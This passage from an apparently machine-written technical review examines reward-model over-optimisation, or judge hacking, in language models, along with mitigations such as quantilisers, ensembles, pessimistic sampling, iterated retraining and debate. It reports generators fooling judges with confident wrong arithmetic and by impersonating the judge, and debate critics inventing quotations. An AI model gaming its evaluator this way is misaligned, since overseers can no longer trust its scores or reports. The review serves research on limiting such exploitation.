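| 4 billion | 14 billion | Answer only | 1630 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | Answer only | 1513 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | Reasoning | 1488 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | Answer only | 1467 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | Reasoning | 1437 |

With a 4-billion-parameter generator, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the rating by 163 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 72% of comparisons. Doubling the generator to 8 billion and keeping the judge at 4 billion did just as well. The highest-rated combination had a judge half the size of its generator.

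This counts against a simple rule that a judge must match its generator, at least if the gold ratings are reliable, which there is some reason to doubt. The researchers examined the best outputs from pairing a 4-billion-parameter generator with an answer-only judge of the same size, and found that 94% began with the same line. The gold evaluator rated these stories highly, but people might have tired of them quickly. Some of the apparent improvement could be over-optimisation that the gold evaluator failed to detect.

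The gold evaluator was also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may have favoured generators trained with answer-only judges. Another learned judge preferred these generators' stories to those of generators trained with reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. An earlier version of this study, submitted to a conference in 2025, is sometimes cited under that year, but it is not independent evidence.

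### Separating the gap from the judge

Wang (2026) tested the two accounts directly in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to answer school mathematics problems. Their judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from several model families. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and had to answer yes or no to whether the solution was right, without doing any working.

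Many of the answers that fooled the judges looked quite ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but ended with

5 + 8 + 28 = 31

The total is 41. The most accurate judge in the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model, still gave this answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. A generator needs no special ability to produce this kind of exploit, because it only has to make a mistake and present it confidently.

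Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the increase in the percentage of wrong answers a judge accepted, divided by the largest possible increase. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge at first accepted 16% of the smaller generator's wrong answers, and later 47%. That is an increase of 31 points out of a possible 84, or a depth of about 37%.

To measure each judge's accuracy, Wang used AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead over the generator was

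lead = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(s / (1 − s))

where a is the judge's AUC and s is the share of problems that the generator could solve. The gap account predicts slower and shallower exploitation when this lead is larger. The table shows the eight pairings in Wang's main comparison, with the leads calculated from this formula.

| Judge | Generator | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps to 50% depth | Later depth |
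|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.8 | 19 | 98% |
| Qwen 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 0.3 | 21 | 97% |
| Llama 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.762 | 1.9 | 39 | 83% |
| Llama 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.697 | 0.4 | 46 | 80% |
| Qwen 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 2.4 | 26 | 82% |
| Qwen 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 1.0 | 37 | 65% |
| Qwen 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 2.7 | 192 (estimated) | 37% |
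| Qwen 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 1.5 | 90 | 41% |

Before training anything against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang specified two comparisons between pairings with different leads. In one, the smaller generator was paired with the 3-billion-parameter judge, which had a lead of 2.4, and the larger generator with the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had a lead of 1.5. On the gap account, the smaller generator should have taken at least as long as the larger one to exploit its judge. Instead, it reached 50% depth in 26 steps, about 3.5 times sooner than the larger generator.

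The other comparison had the same outcome. The judge with a lead of 1.8 failed after the smaller generator had taken 19 steps, and the judge with a lead of 1.0 failed after the larger generator had taken 37. In both comparisons, the less accurate judge failed sooner, even though it had a larger lead over its generator.

Across all 12 pairings, exploitation was shallower when the judge was more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the judge's lead was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. This favours the evaluator account, but 12 pairings are too few to show reliably that one correlation is stronger than the other. The lead is also calculated partly from the AUC, so the two measures overlap.

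The AUC also depends on the generator, not just the judge. All four judges in the table were less accurate on the larger generator's answers than on the smaller one's, even before training. A better generator can therefore make an evaluator less accurate in practice by producing mistakes that are harder to recognise. The gap account partly explains this effect, although it appears in Wang's main measure as a difference in judge accuracy.

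With the judge fixed, the larger generator did not consistently exploit it sooner or more deeply. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger generator reached 50% depth about twice as fast, but the two generators took similar times to reach 30%, and their later depths were close. Wang compares this with Gao and colleagues' result and writes that they had seen contradictory evidence about generator size inside OpenAI, but in their paper that remark is about the minimum amount of data a reward model needs.

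Most of the judges were at least as large as their generators, whereas the gap account is mainly about weaker judges. One additional test paired the 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. This judge did not fail any sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but it was not much less capable than the generator, despite being smaller. It came from a newer family of models and could solve 58.5% of the problems, compared with the generator's 61%.

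Wang's experiment also differs from ordinary over-optimisation, in which true quality rises before it falls. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, and with the weakest judges it collapsed. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could have improved with a better reward. The smaller generator showed no clear gain even with this direct reward. The experiment used one kind of problem, one prompt, no KL penalty and two to four runs per pairing, so its results may not hold for much larger models.

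### Why accuracy can be misleading

The evaluator account requires a measure of an evaluator's quality, and neither size nor accuracy is fully adequate. In Wang's experiment, larger judges were harder to exploit within each model family, but size was a poor guide between families. Exploitation by the smaller generator reached a depth of 37% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

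In the story-writing experiments, a judge's accuracy was an even worse guide to how good a generator it would train. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges of the same size on existing human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched pairings, the answer-only judges produced generators with higher peak ratings. One reasoning judge trained a better generator when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

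Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge may learn arguments that lead to the right verdict on familiar stories but fail on the new stories that optimisation produces. They did not test this explanation. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

Even an evaluator that applies its instructions accurately can also favour worse answers if those instructions are incomplete. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a generator with their strong medical judge, the stricter judges preferred its answers to the original generator's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something,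 and very little penalised mistakes or padding. A larger judge would not solve this problem if it had to follow the same rubrics.

Ba and colleagues linked low reward-model accuracy to exploitation in image generators, which agrees with the evaluator account. However, they compared different reward models rather than one design at several sizes.

### Where the results conflict

The table separates the effect of a larger generator from that of a better evaluator. "Not tested" means the experiment kept that component fixed or could not isolate its effect.

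| Study | Effect of a larger generator | Effect of a better or larger evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Smaller gain, but a peak at almost the same KL divergence | Less over-optimisation |
| Pan and colleagues | True reward fell in five of nine tasks, abruptly in four | Not tested |
| Hou and colleagues | Smaller gain on benchmarks | Modestly better benchmark results |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Not tested | Better chat scores and steadier answer lengths |
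| Kenton and colleagues | Not tested | Slower exploitation |
| Raychev and colleagues, answer-only judges | Higher gold ratings | Higher gold ratings, even above the generator's size |
| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges | Higher peak for the largest generator, but an earlier decline | Mostly higher ratings, with 8 billion slightly ahead of 14 billion |
| Wang | No consistent change in speed or depth | Shallower exploitation within each family |
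| Mahmoud and colleagues | Similar growth in exploitation, with better answers overall | Much less exploitation, tested with one generator size |

The results in the right-hand column are fairly consistent, but those in the left-hand column disagree, even among the experiments with language models. Larger generators peaked earlier with reasoning judges in story writing, but not with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions. The tasks, judges and training methods all differed, so no single cause is clear. Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator moved fewer nats per step, but the story-writing experiments have no reliable measure of distance. If the 8-billion-parameter story-writing model moved unusually fast, its peak might be early in steps but ordinary in KL divergence.

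The studies also use different standards of true quality. Wang could check answers against the correct number, whereas the story ratings came from a gold evaluator related to the judges. Errors shared by the judge and the gold evaluator would hide exploitation, and a larger generator might be better at finding them. Its higher rating would then partly measure how well it had learned to exploit those errors.

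The experiments provide the least evidence about generators that are much more capable than their evaluators. Kenton and colleagues' generator became better than its judge at solving the problems, and exploitation followed, but they trained only one size of generator. Gao and colleagues' larger generator was 500 times the size of their 12-million-parameter reward model, but they doubted that it was capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose. A more capable generator might cross a threshold like those in Pan and colleagues' simulations, and researchers could not predict this from the similar results for small and medium-sized language models.

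## Ways of limiting over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by keeping the generator close to its starting point, making the evaluator's scores more cautious, or giving the evaluator new data or help from another model. Most of these methods also reduce the improvement that optimisation could bring, so stopping earlier is a useful baseline for comparison.

### KL penalties and early stopping

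Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against a reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of several strengths. At a given distance from the original generator, the gold reward was about the same whatever the penalty. A penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. It also let the generator reach a higher proxy reward at the same distance, with no measurable gain in gold reward. The researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments, but warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

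Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later trained a 1-billion-parameter generator to summarise Reddit posts. With a moderate penalty (β = 0.01), the gold reward still peaked at around 100 nats and then fell. With β at 0.001, it collapsed even when they added a protective method of their own, described below.

Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. Suppose labellers prefer the generator's summaries to a reference 65% of the time at one checkpoint and 60% at the next. The developer would need about 1,500 comparisons at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A second reward model is cheaper than labellers but may share the first one's errors. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for setting the KL budget from the amount of data, but it estimates when gains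 stop rather than when harm begins. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers cannot identify the best checkpoint on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

### Quantilisers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how a system chooses actions, instead of how long it trains. Her quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution.

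If q is 1%, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as probable, and all the others become impossible. No action's probability can rise by a factor of more than 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ expected cost under the base distribution / q

The designer does not need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because it multiplies an output's probability by n·u^(n−1), which is at most n.

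The table shows a quantiliser applied to the earlier evaluator with a blind spot, which gives one output in a thousand a score of 10 when its true value is −2.

| Fraction sampled (q) | Largest possible increase in expected cost | Flawed outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 times | 10% | 2.2 |
| 0.2% | 500 times | 50% | 0.7 |
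| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 100% | −2.0 |

When the quantiliser samples from the top 1% of outputs, it does about as well as best-of-80. The share of flawed outputs rises as fast as the guarantee allows, because the evaluator ranks every flawed output at the top.

The main objection to quantilisers is that the base distribution may contain dangerous actions. If one action in a million would be disastrous, a quantiliser with q at 0.1% could choose one as often as once in 1,000 decisions. A learned imitation of human behaviour may also give some probability to actions that no person would take. The risk grows if a quantiliser chooses each step of a plan separately. With q at 10%, a particular three-step sequence could become 1,000 times as probable. A larger q reduces these risks but makes the system less likely to find a good solution that is rare in the base distribution.

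### Asking several evaluators

A reward model outputs a single number without indicating how reliable it is. Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the score may be unreliable. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2024) tried this in Gao and colleagues' setup and found that it reduced over-optimisation. One of their rules uses the lowest score, and another uses the average score minus a penalty for the variance between models.

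Suppose three evaluators score a flawed output 10, −2 and −2, and its true value is −2. The average score of 2 would still beat most ordinary outputs, while the lowest score is correct. But if all three evaluators give it 10, neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals the error.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that generators still exploited an ensemble of reward models when all its members relied on the same misleading feature. Members trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same error, such as favouring long answers. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, not just separate reward training, but even these did not eliminate the problem.

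Ono and colleagues got mixed results with the variance penalty. They used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable with that of a single model. Training with the ensemble gave worse results than ordinary training in all four summarisation settings, but better results in both tests on general instructions. In the worst case, the summaries beat the human-written references only 6% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary training, and using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help.

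### Caution in design tasks and planning

A search that follows gradients can quickly reach designs unlike any in the data. Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, lower the evaluator's scores for such designs. During training, the method starts from recorded designs and follows the evaluator's gradient towards designs with higher predicted scores. It then trains the evaluator to score these new designs lower relative to the recorded ones, while still fitting the recorded measurements. This limits how much a later search can raise the predicted score by moving away from the data. However, nobody has measured the new designs, so the method may also lower the scores of some that really are better.

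An agent that learns from experience simulated by a world model can use a similar penalty for the model's uncertainty. In MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, several world models predict each simulated step and estimate how uncertain their predictions are. MOPO then reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the highest estimate.

The earlier walking robot example shows why the size of the penalty matters. The evaluator's score was the robot's speed, but the true value was speed − speed²/4. With a guidance weight of 6, the true value fell by 3. If an uncertainty penalty happened to equal speed²/4, the same weight would raise the true value by about 1.1, and higher weights would raise it slightly more. With a penalty half that size, the gain would eventually shrink to 0.25 as the weight increased.

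Real uncertainty estimates have no such exact relationship to the error. If the world models were trained on recordings with few closed cupboard doors, they might all predict with high confidence that a robot can push a glass through a closed door. A very large penalty would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also keep the agent close to behaviour in the recordings.

### A less greedy choice between samples

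In best-of-n, drawing more answers raises both the chance of finding an excellent one and the chance of picking an overrated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off and proposes a method that separates the two effects.

Let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the original generator's answers. Best-of-n multiplies any answer's probability by at most n, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most n × ε², and the root-mean-square error can grow to √n × ε. Meanwhile, the loss from not drawing a good enough answer shrinks roughly as 1/n.

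With the best choice of n, the loss that best-of-n can guarantee is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the evaluator's error. Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest loss any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. Cutting the error to an eighth would therefore cut the guaranteed loss to about a quarter with best-of-n, but to an eighth with an ideal method.

Their method, which they call inference-time pessimism, reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

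max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The method sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, it draws many answers, estimates λ from their scores, and then accepts each one with a probability proportional to this factor. The formula comes from replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily.

Under a KL penalty, the factor that multiplies an output's probability grows exponentially with its score. The exploit described earlier starts with a probability of one in a million and scores D higher than ordinary outputs. When D/β is 20, the KL formula makes the exploit 99.8% of the output, while the chi-squared formula multiplies its probability by only about 21, to 0.002%. The chi-squared formula also restrains rare answers that really are excellent, so it needs a smaller β to favour them as strongly.

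For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however many answers the system draws. Quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on the evaluator's error and on how often the original generator gives good answers, and a developer may know neither.

The researchers tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the original generator, first for the pessimistic method and then for best-of-8,192.

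| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The cautious method helped most clearly with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n made the answers worse. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to ideal in such cases. The comparison also favours their method, because they chose the best β for each setting but fixed the number of draws for best-of-n. Best-of-n might do nearly as well if a developer could tune that number.

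### Discounting doubtful updates

Ono and colleagues apply caution to individual training updates. Their algorithm generates several outputs for each prompt and calculates each output's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, so an evaluator error does the most harm when it reverses the advantage's sign.

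A reward model's last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network has computed. Changing the weights by a total of at most ε can change an output's advantage by at most ε times the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is therefore

Δ = size of the advantage / distance from the average features

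The method multiplies each update by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, suppose two outputs are at distance 2 and ε is 0.1. An output with an advantage of 0.5 has a Δ of 0.25, so its update shrinks to 60% of its normal size. An output with an advantage of 0.1 has a Δ of 0.05, so its multiplier is −1, which reverses its update.

After training, Ono and colleagues measured how often a gold evaluator rated each generator's output above a human-written reference. The table compares ordinary training, their method, and the best of three other methods for limiting over-optimisation.

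| Task and generator size | Ordinary training | Sign-based method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3 billion | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5 billion | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3 billion | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

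In the first setting, the sign-based method finished with a higher gold reward than ordinary training reached at its peak, so it did more than imitate early stopping. The advantage was largest when the reward model had little training data. The method adds almost no computing time, but quality collapsed without a strong enough KL penalty. The researchers used the gold evaluator to choose the settings for every method, which a developer in ordinary training could not do.

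The method detects sensitivity to small changes in the last layer, not error. The advantage is a weighted sum of feature differences, so Δ depends on the direction of those differences but not their size. If a flaw changes the features in the direction that the evaluator rewards most, Δ is as large as possible and the method treats the update as fully reliable. A confident mistake can therefore go undetected, as it can in an ensemble whose members agree.

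### Retraining the evaluator

New labels can correct a confident mistake. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much retraining would help. Suppose a generator moves a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds, and each round begins with a newly trained evaluator. Each round then adds

(d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k))

Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, the total over k rounds is

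d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

The first part is the gain from a single round, so retraining adds b × d × log k. With the invented coefficients used earlier, a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, a single round that reaches the peak at d = 4.1 gains 1.0. Covering the same distance in two rounds would gain 1.7, and in four rounds 2.4.

The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances in d add up across rounds. It also predicts unlimited gains from enough rounds, even over a fixed distance, because the fitted curve has an infinite slope at zero. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short. The best-of-n formula has a finite slope at zero, and the same calculation with it gives a × d − b × d²/k, which never exceeds a × d.

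*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of four rounds of RLHF. The experiments used a 410-million-parameter generator, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels. For each of 1,000 prompts, each round added a comparison between two answers from the current generator.

The best approach trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted optimisation from the original generator. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

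Part of this improvement came from more data, since the last reward model learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. But Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the newest 1,000 comparisons in each round. That worked less well than using all of them, but much better than the first round, which also used 1,000. Comparisons of optimised outputs are therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original generator's outputs.

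The researchers did not divide a fixed distance into more rounds, so they did not test the log k formula directly, but their results cast doubt on its assumptions. If a and b were constant, each round of equal length would add the same gain, but the measured gains shrank. The formula also appears to assume that each round continues from the last generator, and that approach did worst. Under it, the generator over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of outputs to learn from.

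These experiments partly support the proposal to improve generators and evaluators together, because an optimised generator can expose mistakes that the evaluator then learns to correct. If optimisation makes a one-in-a-million flaw appear in half of a generator's outputs, about 500 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain one flawed output and one normal one, enough for a new reward model to learn that the flaw is bad. But the successful version also discarded the over-optimised generator after each round, so letting the two develop together without a reset may not be enough. The experiments did not test what happens when the generator also grows larger.

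The new labels also have to be correct. Wolf and colleagues' gold model defined true quality, so it could not mistakenly score a flaw as good. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that generators and evaluators often come to miss the same flaws instead of removing them. This is more likely when another language model supplies the labels, or when people cannot recognise the flaw. If labellers preferred the flawed output in most of those 500 pairs, retraining would make the new evaluator reward such output more reliably.

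### Adding a critic

In debate training, a second model points out mistakes that the evaluator might miss. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, one model learned both to write solutions, as the generator, and to argue that they were wrong, as the critic. A smaller, fixed judge read both sides and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

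With a critic, the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to that peak instead of declining. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The generator also stopped writing text that impersonated the judge. For a developer who cannot measure accuracy, the stability matters more than the extra two points, because choosing the wrong checkpoint sacrifices less accuracy.

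Some of the stability could come from slower training. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. However, in early experiments, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without a critic. This suggests the critic has to keep learning as the generator changes, just as a reward model needs new data.

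Debate also helped when the judge was weakened. Accuracy was highest when the generator could answer the critic before this judge voted. With this extra turn, training with the weakened judge produced a generator almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than retraining to keep working as generators improve, because a more capable generator also makes a more capable critic. They trained only one size of generator, so they have not shown that the critic's help keeps pace with the generator's ability.

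The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but this produced only slow progress.

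Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, also found that debate training made a generator more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems in this study were easier, and that the generator could already solve most of them before debate training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the generator by limiting the length of its reasoning. In both studies, arithmetic or algebra could settle who was right. When two models argue about whether a plan is wise, the judge has no such check, so a persuasive critic could mislead it more easily.
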